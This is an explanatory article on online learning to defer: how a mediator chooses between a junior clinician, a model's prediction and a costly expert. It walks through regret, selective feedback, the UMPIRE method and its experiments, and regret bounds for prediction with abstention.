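# Online mediation between human decisions and algorithmic advice: learning when to defer

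## What does it mean to mediate between a person and a model?

Online mediation is a problem in machine learning about dividing decisions between people and predictive models. A mediator is an algorithm that determines, for each case, whether the person's or the model's judgement takes effect, or what advice the person sees. Often it can also call on a more skilled person, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. "Online" means that the mediator learns as cases arrive, and the mistakes it makes while learning count. The model may be an image classifier or a large language model whose answers somebody reviews.

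*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) uses early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as its running example. A junior clinician must classify each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The clinician might choose "normal" while a model using the same record predicts mild impairment. A senior doctor could fully examine the patient and give a final diagnosis, but senior doctors have little time.

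The junior clinician here is the front-line decision-maker, the fallible person who proposes or makes the decision. The senior doctor is the expert, whom the system can consult at a cost. Jarrett and colleagues treat the expert's answer as the truth, which is a strong assumption for any doctor.

A round starts when the patient's data arrive and the junior proposes a diagnosis. The mediator then accepts the proposal, overrides it with the model's prediction, or requests the expert's opinion. Accepting incurs a loss of 1 if the junior is wrong. Overriding incurs a loss of 1 if the model is wrong, and always adds an intervention cost for making the junior reconsider. Requesting carries no risk of error, since the expert is assumed to be right, but it always incurs a request cost, which Jarrett and colleagues set higher than the intervention cost. Only a request gives the model a new training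 example, because it produces the expert's diagnosis.

### Three arrangements

The simplest way to combine a person and a model is to have the person review each of the model's predictions and accept or reject it, which requires no mediator. But as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of such hybrid systems, people are usually the slow part of the process, so nobody can check everything. There has to be a way to decide which cases get human attention, and researchers have developed three.

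In routing, the mediator reads the case and hands it either to the model or to a person, who decides alone. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation as a current use. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. Handing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction is called deferral. Because the person has not looked at the case yet, the mediator has only the case itself to go on when guessing how well they will do.

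In checking, the person has already committed to an answer, as the junior clinician has. This gives the mediator more evidence, since a diagnosis is usually safer when the junior and the model reach it independently than when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a similar but fixed rule that involves no learning. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

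In the third arrangement, disclosure, the person makes the final decision and the system controls only what the person sees before deciding. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) study when to reveal support information, such as a model's prediction, since revealing it can make decisions worse as well as better. The benefit of revealing it is the person's expected error without the information minus their expected error with it. An accurate prediction therefore has no benefit if the person ignores it in the cases where it would have helped.

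*Beyond AI advice* compares the tie-breaking rule with the usual practice of showing people the AI's recommendation. People who disagreed with correct advice did not adopt it often enough, whereas the second person in the tie-breaking rule often sided with the AI when it was right. The comparison suggests that people do not tell good advice from bad well enough and rely on advice too little overall. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a system in which a person makes the final decision.

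### From the reject option to learning to defer

Routing is the oldest of the three and goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. There, a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, while a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for answering is the probability of being wrong, so the classifier should decline whenever that probability exceeds c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) spells this out for two classes. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that declining should carry a larger penalty than a correct answer and a smaller one than an error. With two classes,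 c must be below 0.5, because a classifier that always picks the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

Chow's rule does not account for what happens to a case after the classifier declines it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that a person still has to decide the case, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. They imagined a melanoma detection model that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues used the term "learning to defer" for rejection that adapts to the person deciding, and proved that the older rejection problem is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

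Mozannar and Sontag gave the problem the form that most later work uses. There are two functions to learn: a classifier h, which predicts a label, and a rejector r, which equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it does not. Write x for the case, y for the correct label and m for the expert's prediction, which may be wrong. The loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

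where E is the average over cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. In words, the system pays for the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and for the expert's errors on the cases it hands over. A consultation fee can go into the second term. The best rejector defers exactly when the expert's chance of being right on that case is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label.

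Minimising this loss directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra label and train on a smoother loss. This loss rewards a high score for the correct label and, whenever the expert was right, a high score for "defer" as well. They prove that minimising it gives the same decisions as the best classifier and rejector for the original loss.

Training the classifier and the rejector together matters when the classifier is simple. In one illustration, the expert is perfect on one group of cases and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If it is trained jointly with the rejector, it can leave the first group to the expert and do well on the other.

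All of this is batch learning, in which someone collects a training set, fits the system once and then deploys it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of the standard version. The pool of experts stays the same, and the training cases come independently from one unchanging distribution. The learner also has the correct label and every expert's prediction for each training case, although some later variants need fewer predictions. The batch loss does not count the work of producing these labels and predictions.

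The assumption that an expert's accuracy stays steady looks doubtful for people. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In a much easier task, labelling small everyday images, they found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. These nine cases don't show how common such declines are, but a rejector fitted to the first half of those sessions would have overestimated the annotators' accuracy in the second.

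Batch learning also separates training from testing, so it doesn't count the errors a system makes during training. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains that online learning interleaves the two, with the algorithm making each prediction before it updates. Counting errors from the start is more appropriate for a mediator in a clinic, because errors on the first patients matter as much as errors on later ones.

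### Regret and feedback

A mediator that starts out ignorant will do worse than one that knew everything from the beginning. Regret is the size of that shortfall. Fix a horizon T, the number of cases over which to judge the mediator, and a comparison policy. Then

Regret(T) = Σ cₜ(aₜ) − Σ cₜ(bₜ)

where both sums run over the cases t = 1, …, T, cₜ(a) is the cost of taking action a on case t, aₜ is the mediator's action and bₜ is the comparison policy's. Orabona traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the word "regret", finding it "charged with emotion", but it stuck.

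The most important question is how regret grows with the horizon T. If regret is linear, meaning proportional to T, the average regret per case stays the same however long the mediator runs. If it is sublinear, the average shrinks towards zero. Researchers call algorithms with sublinear regret "no-regret", which is a little misleading because the total may keep rising.

Orabona's opening example shows how slowly regret can grow. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, then sees the true number and incurs a loss equal to the squared difference. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T against the best single guess after T rounds, even if an opponent picks the numbers to make the player do badly. That is under 32 after a thousand rounds and under 60 after a million. If regret grew by 0.1 every round, it would reach 100 after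 a thousand rounds and 100,000 after a million.

The player in that game sees the true number every time. This is full-information feedback, which lets the learner work out after each case the loss that every available action would have caused. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did.

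Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of the action it chose. A news site, for example, finds out whether a reader clicked on the headline it showed, but not whether the reader would have clicked on a different one. Dang and colleagues work with this kind of feedback. If their system predicts a label, it learns whether that label was right, but not which label was correct if it was wrong. If it defers, it learns whether the chosen expert was right and what the consultation cost. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) stresses that a learner cannot directly assess an action it never takes. The learner therefore needs to explore, which means accepting a worse expected result now to learn something useful for later cases.

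Feedback in the Alzheimer's example is selective. The mediator receives the correct answer only when it defers the case, which Jarrett and colleagues call "abstentive" feedback. Cesa-Bianchi illustrates selective feedback with a spam filter that gets user feedback only on mail that reached the inbox. When the mediator doesn't defer, it saves the expert's time but learns nothing from the case. If it accepts a wrong "normal" in the clinic, the patient goes home and the mediator receives no sign of the error.

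### A worked example

Leave the junior clinician out for a moment, so that the mediator only chooses between the model's prediction and the expert. Half the cases are easy, and the model is right on 90% of them. The other half are hard, and it is right on 50%. An error costs 1, asking costs 0.3, and the expert is always right. These are the expected costs, with regret measured against the best of the four policies:

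| Policy | Easy case | Hard case | Average per case | Regret after 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Never ask | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Ask on easy cases only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Ask on hard cases only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Asking only on hard cases is Chow's rule with c = 0.3, which is to consult the expert when the model's chance of being right is below 70%. Always asking and never asking have the same total loss, and under both, regret grows linearly with the number of cases.

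The regret of 100 depends on the comparison policy, as any regret figure does. Compared with repeating the best single action on every case, "always ask" has no regret, because the only alternative also has a loss of 0.3 per case. Jarrett and colleagues use a much stricter comparison, a policy whose model already matches the expert. In this example, that policy would make no errors and never need to ask, so the regret of "always ask" would be 300.

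Suppose the mediator can tell easy cases from hard ones but does not know how often the model is right on either. If it never asks, bandit feedback would still reveal the model's errors on hard cases, but selective feedback would not, so the mediator could run for years without finding out that the model is guessing on half its cases. If it always asks, it learns how accurate the model is on both kinds of case but never uses that information to decide when to ask.

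A crude compromise is to ask the expert on the first 100 cases, count how often the model agreed, and then follow whichever policy looks better from the counts. Roughly 50 of those cases are easy, and asking adds 0.2 to the regret on each. Asking on the hard cases adds none, because it is the right choice there. The total regret is therefore usually about 10 instead of 100.

About three times in a thousand, though, the model will by chance be right on 35 or more of the 50 hard cases and look good enough to trust. The mediator then stops asking, incurs 0.2 more loss than necessary on each of the remaining 450 hard cases, and never receives the feedback that would correct the mistake. This adds 90 to the total loss over 1,000 cases, and nearly 100,000 over a million.

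## How does a mediator choose between accepting, overriding and asking?

Jarrett and colleagues have the mediator compare its options anew for each patient, rather than use a fixed trial period such as asking the expert about the first 100 cases. They start from a greedy rule, which takes the action with the lowest estimated loss for the current patient, and then reduce the estimated loss of asking the expert when the model could learn from the answer.

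### The cost of a round

Write x for the patient's record, ỹ for the junior's diagnosis and y for the expert's. The model gives each possible diagnosis a probability π̂(·|x), and ŷ is the diagnosis with the highest one. The mediator's policy φ gives the probability of each action once the record and the junior's diagnosis are in. Jarrett and colleagues call the expected cost of a round the system risk:

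R(π̂, φ) = E[ φ(accept) · 1{ỹ ≠ y} + φ(override) · (1{ŷ ≠ y} + k_int) + φ(ask) · k_req ]

Here k_int is the intervention cost, k_req is the request cost, and E averages over patients and the diagnoses by the junior and the expert. A mediator that picks one action outright has φ = 1 for that action and 0 for the others, so only one of the three terms applies to each patient.

Ordinary supervised learning would minimise how often ŷ differs from y across all patients, whereas the system risk directly includes the model's errors only when the mediator overrides. A bad model still does harm in the other rounds because the mediator uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to accept, override or ask.

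Jarrett and colleagues simplify the problem by treating all errors as equally bad, so a missed dementia case counts the same as a false alarm. They also assume that the two fees stay constant, that the diagnoses are about equally common, and that the model starts with one expert-labelled example of each. They assume nothing about the junior, whose accuracy may even change over time.

### The greedy rule

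The mediator doesn't know the true diagnosis when it has to act, so the greedy rule puts the model's probabilities in its place. It compares three numbers and takes the action with the lowest:

- accept: 1 − π̂(ỹ|x)
- override: 1 − π̂(ŷ|x) + k_int
- ask: k_req

Suppose the intervention cost is 0.1, the request cost is 0.6, and the model gives its top diagnosis a probability of 0.45. If the junior chose a diagnosis with a probability of 0.2, the expected cost is 0.80 for accepting, 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65 for overriding and 0.60 for asking, so the mediator asks. If the junior chose the top diagnosis, the expected cost of accepting is 0.55, so the mediator accepts.

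With these fees, the mediator asks only when the junior's diagnosis has a probability below 0.4 and the model's top diagnosis has a probability below 0.5. Overriding is better than accepting only when the probability of the model's top diagnosis exceeds that of the junior's diagnosis by more than 0.1, the intervention cost.

A request cost of 0.6 is close to the highest that makes sense with three diagnoses. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, note that a classifier choosing among n classes should never abstain if abstaining costs more than (n − 1)/n, because the most likely class has a probability of at least 1/n. Jarrett and colleagues set their request cost just below this limit, but their paper prints the fraction upside down, as m/(m − 1) for m diagnoses. With three diagnoses that would be 1.5, which is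 more than the cost of an error, so the greedy rule would never ask at that request cost. The correct fraction is 2/3, which rounds down to the 0.6 they use for a three-class task.

The greedy rule also ignores how accurate the junior is. It uses the model's probability for the junior's diagnosis without treating the junior's choice as evidence. Suppose a junior is right 90% of the time whatever the true diagnosis, and splits the errors evenly between the other two diagnoses. If this junior picks a diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of 0.2, then by Bayes' rule the junior is right with probability 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. Accepting would then have an expected cost of 0.18, but the greedy rule calculates it as 0.80 and so asks the expert at a cost of 0.60.

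Because the rule ignores the junior's record, it is safe to use with a junior whose accuracy is unknown or changing, but it wastes expert time when the junior is good. The mediator finds out whether the junior was right each time it asks the expert, so it could learn the junior's accuracy from those patients, although they are harder than average.

### Confidently wrong

The greedy rule would be optimal if the model were perfect or could not learn any more. While the model is still learning, a mediator following this rule explores only as a side effect. It asks the expert when the probabilities are spread out, and the answer also improves predictions for similar patients.

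This accident doesn't happen when the model is wrong with fairly high confidence. Say the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.7 for a type of patient who has mild impairment, and the junior also picks "normal". The expected loss from accepting appears to be 0.30, half the penalty for asking. The mediator therefore accepts, gets no label, and uses the same model for the next such patient. Labels from other types of patient might eventually shift the prediction, but the rule doesn't direct requests to the patients the model gets wrong.

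Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the greedy rule not separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the cases themselves. If 45% of patients with identical records are normal, 35% are mildly impaired and 20% are at risk of dementia, more labels won't make the next such patient more predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from training the model on too few examples to estimate those proportions well, and more labels can reduce it.

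A mediator can arrive at a probability of 0.45 because the outcome is inherently uncertain or because it has seen too little data. Both are reasons to get help with the current patient, but only a lack of data gives the mediator a further reason to ask, because the answer then helps with later patients too.

### Why standard exploration wastes effort

Only asking gives the mediator any feedback, so its problem differs from a standard bandit problem, in which each action reveals its own loss when chosen. Bandit algorithms would otherwise be a natural choice, because they are designed to explore. With m possible diagnoses, a bandit algorithm would choose among m + 2 actions: accept, ask, or override with any one of the m diagnoses.

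This makes the usual methods fail in different ways. An epsilon-greedy algorithm usually picks the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If it picks evenly among accepting, overriding and asking, two thirds of its random choices will be to accept or override, which gives it nothing to learn from and may let an error through.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms do worse. They treat each action as being as good as the data plausibly allow, on the reasoning that trying an overrated action will correct its estimate. But the mediator already knows the exact loss from asking, so this optimism can lower only the estimated losses from accepting and overriding. If accepting has an estimated loss of 0.55 that could plausibly be 0.40, the algorithm uses 0.40 and therefore asks less often than the greedy rule.

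Russo and Van Roy (2014) give an extreme example of the same failure in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. One of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An additional action never gives the highest reward, but its reward identifies the best ordinary action. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms never choose the additional action because they only choose actions that might be the best. Thompson sampling never chooses it either, because it draws one plausible model at random and takes the best action under that model. Both try the ordinary actions one at a time, so their regret grows in proportion to K, even though taking the additional action once would be enough to find the best one. Asking the expert is like the additional action when accepting a patient's diagnosis would incur a lower loss than asking.

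Jarrett and colleagues call mediation "harder" than a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees details of each case before acting. That is true of accepting and overriding, which give the mediator less feedback than a bandit problem would. Asking gives it more, because it can use the correct diagnosis to work out the loss from every possible action. The difficulty is deciding when that information justifies the penalty for asking.

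Systems built on language models can face the same difficulty. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system does not learn whether an answer it accepted from a language model was correct, and experts can review only as many answers as their queue allows. The language model stays fixed, so the reviews are used to estimate where it is accurate, whereas in the clinic the expert's answers also train the model.

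An obvious fix is to ask the expert with probability ε and otherwise act greedily, so that every experiment produces a label. Jarrett and colleagues call this epsilon-request. However, it chooses patients at random, so it requests many labels that the model could have predicted.

### UMPIRE

The paper's own method, UMPIRE ("uncertainty-modulated policy for intervention and requisition"), keeps the greedy rule except that it discounts the request cost. The discount grows with how much the model would learn from the expert's answer. For each patient, UMPIRE goes through four steps.

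1. **Sample plausible models.** The labels collected so far are compatible with many models. UMPIRE draws a number of them at random, favouring those that fit the labels well, and gets each one's probabilities for the current patient. The average of these is the prediction π̂ that the greedy rule uses.
2. **Measure how far they disagree.** Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 for a certain prediction and log m when all m diagnoses are equally likely. UMPIRE takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions.
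3. **Discount the request cost.** If I is the result of step 2, the discounted cost is (1 − κ·g(I)) · k_req, where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. Jarrett and colleagues choose the constant κ so that the discount reaches 100% when I reaches its maximum, log m.
4. **Apply the greedy rule with the discounted cost.** If asking wins, the expert's diagnosis joins the training data and the model updates. Otherwise the data stay as they were.

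The quantity in step 2 estimates the mutual information between the expert's answer and the model's parameters, which is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Computing this directly would require retraining the model once for every answer the expert might give. But mutual information is symmetric, so UMPIRE can instead estimate how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer, which requires only predictions.

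For the earlier patient, whose top diagnosis has a probability of 0.45, UMPIRE might sample two models. One assigns the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the other assigns 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the averages are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The entropy of these averaged probabilities is 1.049 and the two models' average entropy is 0.990, so the mutual information is about 0.059. This lowers the request cost by about 20%, from 0.60 to 0.48.

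The mediator now asks even when the junior chose the top diagnosis, because the discounted cost of asking, 0.48, is less than the expected cost of accepting, 0.55. The clinic still pays the full 0.60, so it in effect pays an extra 0.05 for the label. If both sampled models had given 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the mutual information and the discount would have been zero, and the mediator would have accepted. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so the greedy rule would make the same choice in each.

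Strong disagreement among the sampled models can also help UMPIRE catch a confident error. Suppose seven of ten sampled models give "normal" a probability of 0.98, and the other three give 0.98 to mild impairment. The average for "normal" is about 0.69, so the greedy rule would accept the junior's "normal" at a cost of 0.31. The disagreement discounts the request cost by about 67%, to 0.20, which is below 0.31, so UMPIRE asks. If all ten models were wrong in the same way, there would be no discount and the error would remain.

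As labels accumulate and the sampled models converge, the discount shrinks and UMPIRE comes to behave like the greedy rule.

### What the theorem supports

The function g comes from the paper's Theorem 1, which bounds how much one more label can be expected to improve the model. Jarrett and colleagues define the expected model risk as the average error of the plausible models, weighted by how plausible each one is. If this risk lies between −b and b, its expected fall after one request is at most

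g(I) = 2b · (exp(W₀((I − 1)/e) + 1) − 1)

where W₀ is the Lambert W function, which undoes the operation w ↦ w·eʷ. The proof starts from the fact that an average taken over the plausible models can't move far unless their weights do. The expected movement of the weights, in a standard measure of the distance between distributions, is exactly the mutual information.

For small I, g(I) is close to 2b·√(2I), so a little disagreement produces a large discount. In the two-model example, the mutual information is about 5% of its maximum and the discount is 20%.

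The theorem is true, but it gives little reason to believe that more informative labels improve the model more. In the theorem, the expert's answer is a random draw from the model's predictions. Under exact Bayesian updating, such a draw leaves the expected weight of every plausible model unchanged. The two models in the example start with a weight of 0.5 each. The first model's weight becomes 0.67 if the expert gives the first diagnosis, 0.29 for the second and 0.50 for the third. Those answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so the expected new weight is still 0.5.

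If the expected weights don't change, neither does the expected average error, so the improvement the theorem bounds is always zero. A label is useful because the mediator can change its prediction after seeing it, but an average over separate models doesn't account for this. The function g is therefore a heuristic, and the case for UMPIRE depends on its experiments.

Mutual information is an imperfect guide to how useful a label will be. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into noise and ignorance is too coarse and has caused confusion. On its analysis, the mutual information that UMPIRE computes only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and the estimate can be very inaccurate.

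A label can also be informative about things that don't affect which action is best. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. Showing everything is always best, because the customer then picks a favourite. A method that rewards information about all the customer's preferences will keep leaving out the favourites to learn how the customer ranks the rest. Russo and Van Roy avoid this by rewarding only information about which action is best.

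UMPIRE rewards information about the model's parameters in general. It can give a large discount for a type of patient the clinic will rarely see again, and it gives the same discount on the clinic's last day as it would with years of patients ahead.

Jarrett and colleagues also don't prove any bound on UMPIRE's regret. Their appendix proves Theorem 1 and formally describes how the feedback differs from a bandit's, but it doesn't show that regret is sublinear. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2025) later gave bounds for a simpler problem, in which the learner has an always-correct expert and there is no front-line decision-maker.

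UMPIRE alone may not have such a guarantee, because it can stop learning. Russo and Van Roy consider a choice between an action known to pay off half the time and another that pays off either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If a fixed rule based only on current beliefs picks the known action, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks that action for ever. UMPIRE can get stuck in the same way on a type of patient for whom the discount is too small. Jarrett and colleagues suggest adding a small probability of asking at random, which would keep providing some labels for every type.

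### The experiments

Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six simulated streams of cases. The two medical streams were the Alzheimer's diagnoses and grades of lung disease in a British registry of people with cystic fibrosis. The others involved spotting gamma rays in telescope data, recognising hand postures, landing a simulated spacecraft, and sorting synthetic points into three categories. They ran each experiment 10 times, with 2,000 rounds per run, or 500 for the synthetic points.

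The experiments simulated both the front-line decision-maker and the expert. The front-line decision-maker gave a wrong answer half the time. The expert's answer was the label in the dataset, except in the spacecraft task, where the expert was a trained AI agent. Every method used a Gaussian process classifier, which provides a distribution of plausible models to sample from.

UMPIRE had the lowest regret on all six. The counts below, which are averages per run of 2,000 patients in the Alzheimer's data, help explain why. An unneeded override is one where a mediator with a perfect model would have accepted or asked. The last column counts patients for whom the junior and the model were both wrong and the mediator didn't ask.

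| Mediator | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Unneeded overrides | Both wrong, expert not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 706 | 250 | 541 |
| Greedy rule | 305 | 333 | 333 |
| Epsilon-request (ε = 10%) | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Asks at random, more often when the discount is larger, but ignores costs | 198 | 333 | 265 |
| Greedy rule plus random requests, matched to UMPIRE's request rate | 128 | 211 | 175 |
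| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

A mediator that always asked would score zero in every column, so the counts mean little unless the mediators ask equally often. Jarrett and colleagues therefore ran UMPIRE first, recorded how its requests were spread over time, and fitted the matched mediator's random requests to the same pattern. Any difference between the two should come from which patients they ask about. UMPIRE accepted 90 wrong diagnoses, 30% fewer than the matched mediator's 128, and the standard deviation across runs was 12 for both.

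On these data, most of UMPIRE's gain over the greedy rule came from asking at a good rate over time, and the rest came from choosing the right patients. The table shows that UMPIRE avoided 215 of the greedy rule's wrong acceptances, while the matched mediator avoided 177 by making requests at random. However, the matched mediator copied its schedule from UMPIRE, and a clinic starting from nothing would have no such schedule.

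On the telescope data, the greedy rule accepted 176 wrong answers, the matched mediator 154 and UMPIRE 112, so choosing the right cases accounted for most of the improvement. But on the cystic fibrosis data, the matched mediator accepted 93 and UMPIRE 80, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

The other rows form an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which matter. UMPIRE takes costs into account, explores on purpose and uses the model's uncertainty to choose cases. Each variant that lacked one or more of these features did worse. Even though it used uncertainty well, the variant that ignored costs accepted more than twice as many wrong diagnoses as UMPIRE.

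When Jarrett and colleagues added noise to the expert's answers in the synthetic task, UMPIRE's lead narrowed because it could not cleanly separate the noise from what the model could learn. They expect the same in early diagnosis, where doctors work from limited information, and UMPIRE's leads on the two medical datasets were somewhat smaller.

The lead also narrowed as the request cost fell. When asking costs nothing, the greedy rule asks about every patient, which leaves no room for improvement. The main experiments kept the request cost near its upper limit, where the greedy rule seldom asks and deliberate exploration helps most. A clinic where consulting a senior doctor costs much less than an error should expect a smaller benefit than the one in the table.

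Further runs with less accurate juniors, wrong in up to 100% of cases, gave the same ranking. No run had a junior who was right more than half the time. Ignoring the junior's accuracy would hurt performance most with such a junior, and a method that took it into account might then beat UMPIRE.

### Where the model of the clinic falls short

The expert's answer counts as the truth, even in the runs with added noise, so the request cost covers only the senior doctor's time. If the senior doctor were wrong on 10% of the patients referred, the true cost of asking in the worked example would be 0.70 instead of 0.60. The greedy rule should then override in the first case, where overriding has a cost of 0.65. The wrong answers would also go into the training data as if they were correct.

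UMPIRE also learns from scratch, with one labelled example per diagnosis. Early on, its model is poor and it asks often, and each request counts in full against its performance. Jarrett and colleagues suggest training it on existing records first, which most clinics could do.

Their calculation of system risk assumes that the junior always accepts an override. In their account of the clinic, however, the mediator only proposes an alternative, and the junior remains responsible for the diagnosis and may refuse. Suppose the model gives its top diagnosis a probability of 0.7 and the junior's a probability of 0.2. The calculated risk of overriding is then 0.40, compared with 0.60 for asking. If the junior adopts the proposal only half the time, whether or not it is right, the expected risk of overriding rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.65, and the mediator should have asked the expert.

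## What can be guaranteed when mistakes show only if someone asks?

Researchers have proved regret bounds for problems simpler than UMPIRE's that have no front-line decision-maker, where the system either predicts the answer itself or abstains and incurs a penalty. How fast its regret must grow depends largely on whether it receives the correct answer after every case, only after it predicts, or only after it abstains, as in the clinic.

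The guarantees also depend on how the cases arise. Some bounds hold even if an imaginary opponent, called an adversary, knows the algorithm and picks cases and correct answers to make it do badly. Others hold only if the cases are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, which is a risky assumption for a clinic whose patients change over the years.

### When the answer always comes out

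Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, study the easiest version. Each of N candidate rules predicts 0 or 1 on every case. The learner sees their predictions and then either predicts or abstains. Abstaining incurs a loss c below 1/2, the expected loss from guessing by coin toss. The learner sees the correct answer either way. The comparison policy is the best single candidate rule, which never abstains.

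Their algorithm gives each rule a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past mistakes. If the rules behind one answer hold 80% of the weight, the learner abstains with probability 40%, twice the minority's share, and otherwise follows the majority. Against an adversary who cannot foresee the algorithm's random draws, its expected regret is at most the smaller of

ln N / (2(1 − 2c)) and √(T ln N / 2).

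The first expression doesn't contain T, so with 100 candidate rules and c = 0.3, regret never exceeds 5.8, however many cases arrive. The second expression, the usual guarantee without abstention, comes to 152 for 10,000 cases. The first bound rises to 115 at c = 0.49 and gives no guarantee at c = 0.5.

Let r be the share of the weight on rules that are wrong about the current case. A learner that picks a rule at random in proportion to its weight has an expected loss of r. Abstention lowers this to r − (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r). The saving is largest when the weight is evenly split, which is also when the learner knows least about which rule to follow. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that these savings offset all but a fixed amount of the loss from learning.

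The result depends heavily on the comparison policy being unable to abstain. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, study a related problem in which the learner chooses which labels to request, and they point out that the advantage vanishes if the comparison policy may abstain too. The learner must then work out whether its chance of error is just above or below the penalty for abstaining, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels if the two differ by ε. A mediator faces this harder comparison, because the best policy for a clinic also sends some patients to the senior doctor.

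### When abstaining hides the answer

A voice assistant can answer a question or ask the user to rephrase it. If it asks, it never finds out whether its answer would have been right. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of feedback, which is the reverse of the mediator's. Each of the K candidates combines a predictor with a rule for when to abstain, so the comparison policy may abstain too.

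They describe the feedback with a graph. Each candidate rule is a point, and an arrow runs from rule A to rule B if following A reveals B's loss. Full-information feedback puts arrows in both directions between every pair of rules, while bandit feedback gives each rule an arrow only to itself. Here the arrows depend on which rules predict and which abstain on a given case. A rule that predicts has arrows to all the others, because following it reveals the correct answer, which determines every rule's loss. A rule that abstains has arrows only to the other abstaining rules, whose loss is c.

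Few arrows are missing from the feedback graph, so regret increases only modestly. Against an adversary, the EXP3-ABS algorithm has regret of at most √(2(c² + 1) T ln K), which is 317 for K = 100 rules, c = 0.3 and T = 10,000 cases.

The missing arrows can still mislead a learner that averages the losses it observes. Suppose one rule abstains on half the cases and is always wrong on the rest. With c = 0.3, its true average loss is 0.65. If the learner keeps following a second rule that always abstains, it observes the first rule's loss only when both abstain, and so estimates that loss at 0.3. Cortes and colleagues had to change the standard confidence-bound algorithm to avoid this bias.

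### Apple tasting

Helmbold and colleagues introduced apple tasting, the classic model of selective feedback, and Raman, Subedi and colleagues later developed it in *Apple Tasting* (2023). A learner tastes or discards each apple in a stream. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a mediator, tasting corresponds to asking the expert, and a good apple is a case that needed the expert.

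Helmbold and colleagues assumed that some candidate rule labels every apple correctly, though an adversary may pick the rule and the apples. They started from a learner that sees every label and makes at most M₊ needless tastings and M₋ wrongful discards. They showed how to convert it into a randomised learner for apple tasting that makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes on average. The second term is the price of not seeing the discarded apples. Suppose the learner tastes each apple it would have discarded with probability p. That adds at most pT needless tastings. It also takes 1/p wrongful discards, on average, to discover each of the M₋ errors. With T = 10,000 and M₋ = 4, the best choice is p = 2%, which gives up to 200 needless tastings and 200 undetected errors.

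They also proved a lower bound on mistakes. If an adversary can force every deterministic learner that sees all the labels to make at least M₊ needless tastings or M₋ wrongful discards, then every apple taster makes at least ½·min(½√(T·M₋), M₊) mistakes on average.

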